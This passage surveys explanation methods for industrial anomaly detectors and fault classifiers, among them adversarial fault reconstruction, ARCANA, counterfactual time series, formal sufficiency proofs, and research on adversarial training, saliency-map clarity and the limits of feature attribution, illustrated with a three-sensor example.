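The subscript p stands for the chosen measure of distance, which is straight-line distance by default, and η is the budget. This method, called adversarial fault reconstruction, uses projected gradient descent. The algorithm starts at the faulty reading, computes the gradient of the score, and takes a step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step goes outside the budget, the algorithm moves back to the nearest point within it. It then repeats the process. With steps a quarter the size of the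 gradient, the reading (13, 10, 10) becomes (12, 10.5, 10.5), then (11.5, 10.75, 10.75), and approaches (11, 11, 11).

In this example, reaching a score of zero requires a budget of at least 2.45. With a budget of 3, both (11, 11, 11) and (10, 10, 10) are reachable and score zero, so the problem as stated has more than one solution. Gradient descent ends at (11, 11, 11) because of where it starts and how it moves. For linear detectors, Zhuo and colleagues can also limit how many sensors change and find the best repair exactly, using an optimiser that decides which sensors may change. For neural networks they use gradient descent, which may miss the best repair.

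The full method, ABIGX, then applies integrated gradients with the repaired reading as the baseline.

For a PCA detector, the straight-line repair moves the reading to the nearest normal one. Integrated gradients match the contribution plot when they use that normal reading as the baseline, because the gradient rises linearly from zero there to 2r at the faulty reading. Its average is therefore r, which is also the difference between the two readings. The same calculation gives RBC if only sensor i may change. The average gradient for that sensor is still r_i, but the repair changes the sensor's reading by r_i / c_ii, and the product is its RBC. The contribution plot and RBC therefore differ only in whether the repair may change every sensor or just one.

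With its default distance, ABIGX can therefore improve on the contribution plot only for non-linear models, where the simple formulas no longer hold.

### Smearing between fault classes

Zhuo and colleagues also apply ABIGX to fault classifiers. These have no reconstruction error, so they instead score a reading by the squared distance between the network's internal representation of it, usually the output of the second-to-last layer, and the average representation of normal readings.

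Smearing can be studied in an artificial problem with N fault types. Each type raises a different variable by f, and all variables carry random noise with standard deviation σ. In the linear classifier that best separates the classes, each fault type's score has a weight of N/(2N − 1) on the variable that the fault raises and −1/(2N − 1) on every variable raised by another fault type. Variables that never fail have zero weight. The negative weights cause the smearing.

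They measure smearing as the total attribution of the healthy variables divided by that of the faulty one:

gradient: (N − 1)/N

integrated gradients from the normal average: (N − 1)/N · √(2/π) · σ/f

With ten fault types and a fault five times the size of the noise, the ratios are 0.90 and 0.14. Integrated gradients do better because they multiply each weight by how far its variable has moved, and healthy variables have hardly moved.

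According to a further theorem, ABIGX smears less than integrated gradients, but the proof drops an absolute value. The repair in this problem also shifts the healthy variables in proportion to the size of the fault. As faults grow, the healthy variables' share of the attribution therefore levels off under ABIGX, while it keeps shrinking under integrated gradients. If the absolute value is restored and the proof's other approximations are kept, ABIGX smears more than integrated gradients for ten fault types once the fault exceeds about 15 times the noise. The theorem still holds for moderate faults in this simplified setting, and the largest faults are usually the easiest to diagnose anyway.

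Zhuo and colleagues give a second argument that does not depend on the theorem. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a normal reading to a faulty one, and that line can cross a region where the classifier would report a different fault. In a sample from the Tennessee Eastman process, the gradient in such a region was unrelated to the faulty variable. A path that starts at the nearest repair is more likely to avoid these regions.

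### How the measure of distance changes the diagnosis

The three-sensor detector gives a score of zero whenever the sensors agree. The agreeing reading closest to (13, 10, 10) depends on how one measures the change.

| Measure of the change | Closest normal reading | Change to each sensor | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sensors changed | (10, 10, 10) | −3, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the changes | (10, 10, 10) | −3, 0, 0 | 3 |
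| Straight-line distance | (11, 11, 11) | −2, +1, +1 | 2.45 |
| Largest single change | (11.5, 11.5, 11.5) | −1.5, +1.5, +1.5 | 1.5 |

A technician would replace one sensor after seeing the first repair, but would suspect all three equally after seeing the last. The detector scores all of these readings as zero, so its scores cannot be used to choose between the repairs, as with the baselines for integrated gradients.

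Choosing how to measure the size of a change means making an assumption about how the plant fails. Counting or summing the changes favours repairs to a few sensors, which suits independent sensor faults. Straight-line distance spreads the repair across more sensors, which suits disturbances that affect many readings a little. Either assumption can be wrong. If the second and third sensors share a power supply that has failed, the true level is 13, and the one-sensor repair changes the reading from the only working sensor. Engineers who trust some sensors more than others can give changes to those sensors more weight. If the changes are summed and a change to the first sensor has more than twice the weight of the same change to either of the others, the smallest repair becomes (13, 13, 13).

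Another decision is how far to change the reading. If the control limit is 1.5, lowering the first reading to 11.5 brings the score down to the limit and silences the alarm, but it implies a sensor error of 1.5, half the real error. Fault reconstruction therefore continues until the score is as low as possible. A search that stops at the threshold instead measures the alarm's adversarial robustness, the size of the smallest change that silences it.

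### ARCANA: a sparse repair for autoencoders

Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, developed ARCANA to undo smearing in autoencoders. They assume that a turbine failure is local and disturbs only a few measurements. ARCANA looks for a bias vector b, a list of corrections that makes the reading x + b look normal while leaving most sensors alone. Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, where the method serves to investigate heating faults, write the quantity to minimise as

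loss(b) = (1 − α) · ½ · ‖(x + b) − AE(x + b)‖² + α · ‖b‖₁

AE is the trained autoencoder, and ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the corrections. The first term is small when the corrected reading looks normal, and the second is small when the corrections are few and small. α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

The search begins with b equal to the reconstruction minus the reading, so the first corrected reading is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The Adam optimiser then adjusts b using the gradient of the loss, while the autoencoder stays fixed. ARCANA then averages the size of each sensor's correction over the alarm period and scales the averages to add up to 1. The scaling makes sensors easy to compare, but the results don't show whether a sensor read too high or too low, because the averages ignore the sign of each correction.

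The three-sensor detector shows how much the settings matter. With α = 0.5, the loss is lowest at (11.5, 10, 10), and the first sensor receives all of the importance. The penalty halves the estimated error but removes the smearing. With α = 0.8, the value in both papers, the penalty outweighs the gain from any correction, so the loss is lowest at the original reading, (13, 10, 10).

ARCANA would still return an answer in that case, because it usually stops early. Energy Fault Detector's *energy_fault_detector.root_cause_analysis.arcana* page documents the open-source version and lists defaults of 400 steps and a learning rate of 0.001. Adam changes each value by roughly the learning rate per step, so each value in the correction can move about 0.4 in total. If the example's readings are in standard deviations, the search starts at (11, 11, 11) and stops near (11.4, 10.6, 10.6). The first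 sensor's share has then risen from 50% to 57%, and most of the result is still the raw reconstruction error. Running the method for longer, and with several values of α, would show whether the ranking holds.

Roelofs and colleagues note that most failures have more than one possible explanation because measurements are correlated, but ARCANA returns only one, whatever its settings. They suggest a Bayesian version that could find several.

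### Counterfactual signals

An engineer can plot a repaired signal over the recorded one, so it carries more information than a list of importances. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that produces such signals for windows of 64 time steps. The researchers found that an unrestricted search changes nearly all the signals, so their method first selects those whose error stays high for more than 90% of the window. It then uses gradient descent to lower the anomaly score by changing only the selected signals.

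The method was compared with two simpler ones, an unrestricted search and the autoencoder's own reconstruction. For a PCA detector, that reconstruction is the straight-line repair. The two datasets came from SKAB, a laboratory rig that pumps water in a loop, and from a truck in service. Validity is the share of altered windows that the detector accepts as normal.

| Method | SKAB: validity | SKAB: signals changed | Truck: validity | Truck: signals changed |
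|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrestricted search | 72% | 100% | 93% | 99% |
| Search on selected signals | 67% | 16% | 99% | 17% |

Restricting the search did not worsen the results on the truck data, but on SKAB a third of the alarms persisted after 75,000 steps of adjustment. The method silenced the same share of false alarms as real ones on SKAB, 68%, so a valid counterfactual is no evidence that the alarm was justified.

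The selection step is weak because it picks signals by their reconstruction error. If smearing gives a healthy sensor the largest error, the search can change only the wrong signal, yet the result may still be valid.

Two of their examples show what a counterfactual signal can and cannot do. In the truck data, a signal that normally has a correlation of 0.99 with a neighbouring signal had gone flat. Counterfactuals for this type of fault restored the correlation to 0.93. An engineer who sees the flat line beside the restored curve can reasonably suspect a broken sensor. In the SKAB data, a rotor was out of balance, and the counterfactual showed lower vibration. That correctly describes normal operation, but the sensors were working, and correcting their readings would not rebalance the rotor.

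### Proving which readings suffice for an alarm

All of these searches can miss a smaller repair. Formal explanations avoid this by treating the model as a set of logical statements and using a solver to prove facts about it. A set of features S suffices for a decision if

every input x′ that agrees with x on S receives the same decision as x

and the set is minimal if no feature can be removed from it. With a control limit of 1.5, the first two readings of (13, 10, 10) suffice for the alarm. They differ by 3, and whatever the third sensor reads, the score is at least 4.5. The first and third readings suffice for the same reason. The second and third do not, because the first sensor could have agreed with them.

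To silence the alarm, a repair must change at least one reading in every sufficient set. Changing the first sensor's reading does this, and so does changing the second and third together. These repairs match the two physical explanations, that one sensor reads high or that two read low. The formal method finds both without a measure of distance, but it does not determine which is more likely.

*Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) applies the idea to classifiers of network traffic built from many decision trees. Trees translate easily into logic. Each test, such as "feature 1 exceeds 0.5", becomes a true-or-false variable, and each path to a leaf becomes a combination of these variables. The solver then searches for a minimal sufficient set. The average rank correlation between feature rankings from the formal explanations and those from other methods was only 0.14 for SHAP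 and 0.18 for LIME.

They conclude that their method is more correct. It is certainly correct about sufficiency, but SHAP and LIME estimate how much each feature matters, and a feature can matter a lot without belonging to the particular minimal set the solver returned. In the three-sensor example, a solver that returns the first and second readings leaves out the third, which plays exactly the same role as the second.

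The guarantee also covers every possible input, including combinations that the plant could never produce, so the sets may contain readings that physics makes redundant. Such guarantees are harder to prove for neural networks. Zhuo and colleagues mention exact methods for networks built from piecewise-linear units, but chose gradient descent for their own.

An attacker can use the same proofs. Jemaa and colleagues used their explanations to choose which features to alter, and the model then classified as normal 67% of the records it had previously classified as attacks. Only 13% of the normal records switched to attacks.

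### When a counterfactual is only an adversarial example

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) describes the standard way to find a counterfactual, which is to minimise a weighted sum of a term that rewards a change of decision and a term that penalises distance from the original input. An adversarial attack minimises the score within a fixed distance of that input, and for a suitable weight the two problems have the same solution. Zhuo and colleagues accept this equivalence and regard counterfactuals as a generalisation of adversarial examples.

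The objection is that adversarial examples are known for changing a model's output without changing the object being classified. A photograph of a cat still shows the same cat after imperceptible noise is added. Similarly, minute changes to hundreds of readings might silence an alarm without correcting any fault, and an engineer could learn nothing about the plant from them. Even the simple three-sensor detector allows this in a mild form when the control limit is 1.5. The reading (12, 10.5, 10.5) raises no alarm, although the sensors still disagree by half as much as before.

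Whether this disqualifies the explanation depends on its purpose. An adversarial example is a faithful result for someone auditing the detector, because it shows what the alarm depends on, even if that dependence is absurd. But someone repairing the plant needs the altered reading to describe a healthy plant. Researchers have tried to meet this requirement by changing the model and by constraining the search.

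In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) trained image classifiers to resist small perturbations, so that an attack has to make larger, recognisable changes to succeed. One network had failed to recognise a tabby cat, and the attack that corrected the error strengthened the stripes and whiskers, which had too little contrast in the original. For a chest X-ray, they propose producing one version that the network classifies as free of nodules and another that emphasises the nodule, for a person to compare. They found that the attacks often altered areas that Grad-CAM had not highlighted, and they attribute this to Grad-CAM's linear approximation of the network.

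Making their network more robust also made it less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, it classified 68.4% of unaltered images correctly, against 90.9% for an earlier robust network, although it withstood attacks more than twice as large before losing all predictive power. The explanations also describe only the robust network's decisions. An operator who already runs an ordinary detector would have to replace it, because explanations from a retrained copy may not apply to the original.

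Other researchers leave the model unchanged and restrict the search to plausible inputs. In a plausible time series, the values must be consistent over time as well as in range. Schlegel and Seidl note that a change at one moment may require matching changes at later moments, and a sudden jump in a repaired signal can be as unrealistic as the fault. Some methods therefore copy segments from real recordings of the other class.

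In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) use a variational autoencoder to keep the altered signal realistic. They search among the autoencoder's compressed codes, starting from the average code of similar examples of the desired class, and penalise codes far from the centre of the distribution. Every candidate is therefore a signal the decoder can generate. They tested the method on a classifier of hand gestures recorded by radar, which is very different from a plant alarm, but the signals are similarly interdependent.

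| Method | Size of the change | Validity | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFProto | 1.8 | 52.5% | 0% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 28.8 | 100% | 71.9% |
| TSEvo | 50.6 | 100% | 3.1% |
| CoMTE | 63.4 | 100% | 68.8% |
| GenFacts | 97.5 | 100% | 87.5% |
| SPARCE | 450.6 | 94.5% | 0% |

The smallest changes were never plausible, which supports the objection to minimal counterfactuals, but neither were the largest, so allowing more change doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Seifi and colleagues removed the penalty on unusual codes, plausibility fell from 87.5% to 68.8%.

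The plausibility test is itself a form of anomaly detection. A counterfactual passes if a group of isolation forests, a common type of detector, accepts it and it lies close enough to the training data. Explaining an alarm with this test therefore relies on a second detector to check the first, and both may have learned from the same incomplete record of normal operation. The constraint also makes the explanation less faithful to the detector that raised the alarm, because the result depends partly on what the generator can produce.

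Even a perfect plausibility test would not narrow the repairs to one, because (10, 10, 10), (11, 11, 11) and (13, 13, 13) would all pass it.

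## What is known about gradients, robust training and the limits of attribution

Training a model to withstand adversarial perturbations changes its gradients as well as its decisions. Saliency maps from such models are often easier to read, and several groups have tried to prove why. Other researchers have proved limits on what can be learned about a model from its gradients and attributions. Nearly all the experiments use image classifiers, so applying the results to an anomaly score takes some care. The three-sensor detector is simple enough to check many of these results by hand.

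### Adversarial training and clearer maps

Neural networks usually tolerate a good deal of random noise, yet a much smaller change in the worst direction can alter their decision, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. Adversarial training adds such worst-case changes to the training data. It looks for the model parameters θ that

minimise the average over training examples of: max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every feature i

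Here y is the correct label and ε is the budget, the most that any one feature may change. For each batch of examples, the algorithm takes several projected gradient steps, as in adversarial fault reconstruction, but in the direction that raises the loss. It then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. Each update therefore takes several times as much computation as in ordinary training.

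A linear forecasting detector shows what this does to a gradient. Suppose the model predicts one sensor's reading y as a weighted sum w·x of the other sensors' readings. The worst perturbation moves every sensor by ε in whichever direction increases the error, so

max (y − w·(x + δ))² = ( |y − w·x| + ε · Σ|w_i| )²

The weights w_i are the gradient of the prediction, so adversarial training penalises the sum of absolute gradients. Its only purpose, however, is to make the model robust.

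In image classifiers, the saliency maps of ordinary networks tend to look like noise, while those of robust networks often show parts of the object. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, tested this with 2,400 training photographs of three types of skin lesion. The robust network's maps concentrated on the lesion and, in melanomas, on areas of varying colour. The researchers judged the maps by eye. They considered the existing numerical tests unsuitable because those tests perturb the input, which makes less sense for a model trained to ignore perturbations.

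Some of the robust network's maps highlighted hairs or dark regions, and others stayed noisy. The size of the training perturbation also changed the maps considerably. A reader can't tell from the map alone whether a highlighted hair means that the map is poor or that the network really uses hairs. The second is possible, since the defect detector that Kauffmann and colleagues examined used irrelevant image detail.

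Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether interpretable gradients make a network more robust, rather than the reverse. They trained networks on two standard image datasets to have small gradients that matched clear saliency maps, and the networks became more robust. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, so the new networks might simply have copied its robustness. Smoothing the targets with SmoothGrad increased robustness further, which suggests that copying doesn't fully explain the gain. The method isn't a practical defence because it needs a robust network to begin with.

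### Robustness and alignment in a linear model

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the clearer maps geometrically. They start with a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum:

Ψ(x) = ⟨x, z⟩ = z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ + …

The gradient of Ψ is the list of weights z, whatever the input. To reach the boundary between the classes, a perturbation must bring the sum to zero. A perturbation of a given length changes the sum most when it points along z, and the change is then its length times ‖z‖. The distance to the boundary is therefore

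ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

The left side is the adversarial robustness at x. Etmann and colleagues call the right side the alignment between the input and its saliency map. It equals the length of x times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. For a given input, the more robust of two linear classifiers therefore has the gradient that is more closely aligned with the input.

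For the input (3, 4), a classifier that uses only the first feature has weights (1, 0), and its boundary is 3 units away. A classifier with weights (3, 4) has its boundary 5 units away, which is the largest possible distance, and its gradient equals the input.

If we add a constant b to the weighted sum, the distance no longer equals the alignment. The distance becomes |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖, which can differ from the alignment by up to |b| / ‖z‖. Anomaly detectors always have such a constant because they compare the score with a control limit.

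A PCA detector's score is not a weighted sum, but its alignment is still simply the square root of the SPE. The gradient is twice the residual. For the reading (13, 10, 10), the alignment is √6, or about 2.45, which is also the straight-line distance to the nearest reading with a score of zero. With a control limit of 1.5, silencing the alarm takes a shorter move of √6 − √1.5, or about 1.22. Alignment and robustness are still linked, but the alignment gives an engineer no information beyond the score. The gradient (4, −2, −2) does not resemble the reading either, since the angle between them is about 83 degrees. Sensor readings also have no shape that an engineer could recognise in a saliency map, as a viewer can recognise the photographed dog.

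In neural networks the link weakens for several reasons. For a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, Etmann and colleagues proved that each class score splits into two parts:

Ψ(x) = ⟨x, ∇ₓΨ(x)⟩ + ⟨b, ∇_bΨ(x)⟩

The list b contains all the constants inside the network. Only the first part involves the alignment, and the second acts like the constant in the linear case. With more than two classes, the distance to the boundary also depends on the difference between the gradients for the chosen class and its closest rival, but a saliency map usually shows only the chosen class. Finally, the gradient describes the network near x, and the boundary may be too far away for that description to hold. This last problem turned out to be small, since distances estimated from the gradients closely tracked those that a strong attack found.

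The experiments used 16 networks for handwritten digits and a series of larger networks for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, all made robust by penalising large gradients rather than by adversarial training. On both datasets, networks with a higher median robustness had a higher median alignment, although the alignment levelled off for digits. For individual inputs, robustness and alignment were closely correlated in a digit network but not visibly correlated in an ImageNet network. Choosing a robust model may therefore improve saliency maps on average without making the map for any particular alarm more trustworthy.

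### Why bounded perturbations favour sparse maps

Saliency maps of robust networks are also often sparse, meaning most entries are close to zero. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that helps explain this. The theorem covers two-class networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which they call two-layer networks.

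They begin with a training objective that has three terms:

average loss + ε · TV_ε + λ · (weight decay)

TV_ε is the furthest the output can move towards the wrong class when each feature changes by at most ε, averaged over the training examples and divided by ε. The first two terms together are exactly adversarial training for certain loss functions, and a close variant of it for the loss that most classifiers use. Weight decay, which is half the sum of the squared weights, prevents the weights from growing without limit.

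The next step is to let the budget ε shrink towards zero. For a tiny perturbation, the output can move by about

ε · Σ |∂f/∂x_i|

because an attacker can move every feature by the full ε in the harmful direction. Dividing by ε leaves the sum of absolute gradients. While ε shrinks, the training set and the hidden layer must grow fast enough for the average loss on the training data to reflect the loss on new data. With n training examples, one allowed schedule uses n neurons and sets both ε and λ to n^(−1/3).

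According to the theorem, a sequence of networks that minimise this objective then contains a subsequence approaching a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. When several classifiers achieve that loss, the limit is one that minimises

(average over inputs of Σ |∂f/∂x_i|) + α · (complexity)

Complexity is the smallest amount of weight decay with which a network of any width could compute the same function, and α is the limit of the ratio λ/ε. Adversarial training thus selects, among equally good classifiers, one with small absolute gradients.

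The final step, from a small sum to a sparse map, relies on a well-known tendency that is not part of the theorem. For example, suppose a linear forecaster predicts a target that always equals the reading of sensor A, and sensor B always reads half of A. Many pairs of weights then predict the target perfectly.

| Weights on A and B | Sum of absolute weights | Straight-line length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
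| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Training against perturbations bounded separately for each sensor favours the smallest sum of absolute weights, so the model uses only sensor A. If the bound is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, training penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector instead, and the model uses both sensors.

The choice of weights affects smearing. A model that ignores B still predicts the target correctly when B fails, but a fault in A distorts the prediction more than it would with weights of (0.8, 0.4). Which weights the penalty favours also depends on the units. If engineers standardise both sensors, as they commonly do, every split of positive weights between A and B has the same sum, and the penalty no longer favours a sparse solution. Duplicated sensors are common in plants, so adversarial training may sparsify plant maps less than image maps.

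The theorem also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal solution, which ordinary training does not guarantee, and that weight decay and the adversarial term shrink at the same rate. It does not cover deep networks or a fixed budget, and for most loss functions it covers only the variant of adversarial training.

Lunk and colleagues' experiments extend somewhat beyond these limits. They measured sparsity on a scale from 0, where all gradient entries have the same size, to 1, where only one entry is non-zero. In two-layer networks that distinguished photographs of frogs from photographs of ships, sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with their own objective. Weight decay alone had no effect. In deeper networks, sparsity also rose with the perturbation budget, on both small photographs and ImageNet. When they bounded the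 straight-line size of the perturbations instead, sparsity stayed about the same or fell, as the theory suggests. Gradient entries were rarely exactly zero, so the maps are sparse only in the sense that most entries are very small.

Margeloiu and colleagues used straight-line perturbations and still found the maps clearer, so something other than sparsity must also contribute to clarity. Sparsity is also no evidence that an attribution is correct. For the three-sensor alarm, the attribution (0, 6, 0) would be perfectly sparse but would attribute the whole alarm to a healthy sensor.

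### Sparser maps can be less stable

A map that changes greatly after a trivial change in the readings is hard to act on. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, first worked out when this happens in a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), where H is a smooth function:

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The gradient can change quickly only if H curves sharply, which H″ measures, or the weights are large. A PCA detector's gradient changes by at most twice the distance between two readings, but neural-network detectors have no such general guarantee.

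A study reported in March 2026 tested two kinds of stability in image classifiers. To test input-side stability, it added random noise that did not change the classifier's decision and compared the saliency maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more similar on all three datasets: FMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette (larger photographs).

Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the logits, the class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. The measure is the largest ratio, among nearby inputs with the same predicted class, of

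(relative change in the map) / (change in the logits)

A higher ratio is worse because it means the explanation changes while the output hardly does. By this measure, adversarial training made the saliency maps less stable. To counter this, Bhusal and colleagues inserted a smoothing block after the network's first block of layers. It blurs each internal feature map with a 3×3 filter, recombines the results using learned weights and adds them to the original maps. The figures below are for plain gradients.

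| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST | Output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| FMNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
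| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | Output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Smoothing removed about two thirds of the added instability on FMNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNette by four points, on top of the 25 already lost to adversarial training. The results also depended on the type of filter. On FMNIST, a median filter made plain gradients more stable than ordinary training did, but made integrated gradients less stable than adversarial training alone did.

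Part of the apparent trade-off may come from the measure. It divides the change in each map entry by that entry's original value, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as a 200% change, and sparse maps contain many such tiny entries. The measure also divides by the change in the model's logits, which tends to be smaller for a robust model. The ratio could therefore rise even if the two maps look the same to a reader.

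Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for 20 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 with ordinary training to 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with added smoothing. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed one as the easiest to understand.

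These ratings measure plausibility, because the students did not have to predict what the network would do or catch its mistakes. The maps they trusted more came from networks about ten points less accurate. A plant engineer would also have to adapt the blurring, which works on images because neighbouring pixels usually belong together. In a window of plant data, neighbouring moments belong together, but neighbouring columns may hold readings from a valve and an unrelated thermometer, so the filter should run only along time.

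### Gradients that describe the data

An ordinary classifier's gradients also have some structure, although nothing in its training demands it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggest that they reflect the data more than the decision. One can read a logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant:

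∇ log p(x | class i) = ∇ f_i(x)

where f_i is the logit of class i. The gradient then points towards inputs that are more typical of the class. On this view, a saliency map looks meaningful if the density implied by the network happens to resemble that of real images.

To test the idea, they trained some networks to bring the implied density closer to the data and others to push it away. They then generated images from each network and checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class. The classifier recognised 59% of images from an ordinary network, 73% from networks trained to bring the density closer and 16% from those trained to push it away. Networks trained with a simple penalty on gradient size did best, at 80%.

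Gradients from the networks with the better densities also identified unimportant pixels more accurately, even when the researchers tested this by deleting the pixels from the ordinary network's input. Another network's gradients therefore explained the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own did. This casts doubt on clear maps as evidence of faithfulness, because a map may look right by showing what images of that class look like, whether or not the network relies on those features.

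Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju gave a related account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. In their terms, a model is off-manifold robust if its output changes less when an input leaves this surface than when the input moves along it. The gradient of such a model lies almost along the surface, so it looks like part of a realistic image. They show that an ideally accurate classifier has this property, and that excessive robust training can also suppress the model's useful responses to changes along the surface.

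A detector based on reconstruction error must do the opposite, keeping its score low while the readings move along the surface of normal operation and raising it when they leave. In the three-sensor detector, that surface is the line on which all sensors agree, and the gradient (4, −2, −2) is perpendicular to it. Making this detector robust off the manifold would stop it from detecting faults. The off-manifold account may therefore apply to fault classifiers, but it gives no reason to expect clearer gradients from adversarially trained anomaly detectors.

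### Changing the gradient without changing the decision

Srinivas and Fleuret also found a simple way to give a classifier almost any gradient. A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, because g(x) cancels in the softmax. However, it changes each logit's gradient by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a standard image network. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits were badly distorted, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

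A single anomaly score has no softmax, so adding a function to it changes the score, and this particular trick fails. Srinivas and Fleuret describe another that still works, which is to add a tiny but very rapid wave. In the three-sensor detector, adding

0.01 · sin(1000 · x₂)

never changes the score by more than 0.01. At the reading (13, 10, 10), however, it changes the gradient from (4, −2, −2) to about (4, −11.5, −2), so a healthy sensor ranks first. Integrated gradients barely react, because the ups and downs of the wave cancel along the path and no attribution can change by more than 0.02. Occlusion is similarly safe. A trained detector is unlikely to contain such a regular wave, but its score may have small irregularities left over from training, and those affect the plain gradient most.

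If only the alarms matter and not the exact score, there is more freedom. With a control limit of 1.5, the score

1.5 + (SPE(x) − 1.5) · exp(2(x₂ − 10))

raises an alarm for exactly the same readings as the SPE, since the exponential is always positive. Both scores equal 6 at (13, 10, 10). The new gradient there is (4, 7, −2), which again puts a healthy sensor first. The smallest change that silences the alarm is the same for both detectors, because it depends only on which readings raise an alarm. This is an advantage of adversarial explanations for comparing detectors that use different scores. Someone explaining one known score, such as the SPE, can simply use its gradient.

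Integrated gradients can also change when the zero of the measuring scale moves, as the gradient multiplied by the input did in the three-sensor example. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients are the same, but their integrated gradients with a baseline of zero differ, because zero is black for one network and white for the other. Using a black image as the baseline for both removes the difference.

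### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Integrated gradients and SHAP owe much of their popularity to two mathematical properties. An attribution method is complete if the attributions φ_j add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would receive from its own function alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every method that is both complete and linear can be useless for certain questions.

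These questions concern what happens to the output when one feature changes within some range around its present value. One example is whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, which a rejected loan applicant might ask about income. Another is whether the output responds to the feature at all, as when a doctor wants to know if a network uses the watermark on an X-ray. In each case, someone sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about the model. For any rule for choosing, the theorem states that

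specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the second hypothesis is true, and specificity is the guaranteed rate when the first is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit.

The proof relies on the fact that a complete attribution depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which lies outside the range in question. One can therefore keep the model fixed inside the range and adjust it outside until the feature receives any desired attribution. Two models that respond in opposite ways near x can then share the same attribution. The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to allow these adjustments, and moderately sized neural networks usually are.

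Both kinds of error appear in the three-sensor detector. With the baseline (10, 10, 10), integrated gradients give the second sensor an attribution of zero, yet a small rise in its reading lowers the score by twice as much. With the baseline (13, 13, 13), the second sensor receives +3, which suggests that higher readings raise the score, when they lower it. The plain gradient is correct in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can always be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

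The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may behave better than specially constructed ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. Under their conditions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both kinds of question. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Plant readings are more like such tables than like photographs, so these results modestly support using simple gradients in anomaly detection. This agrees with Fung and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients did not improve on simple gradients.

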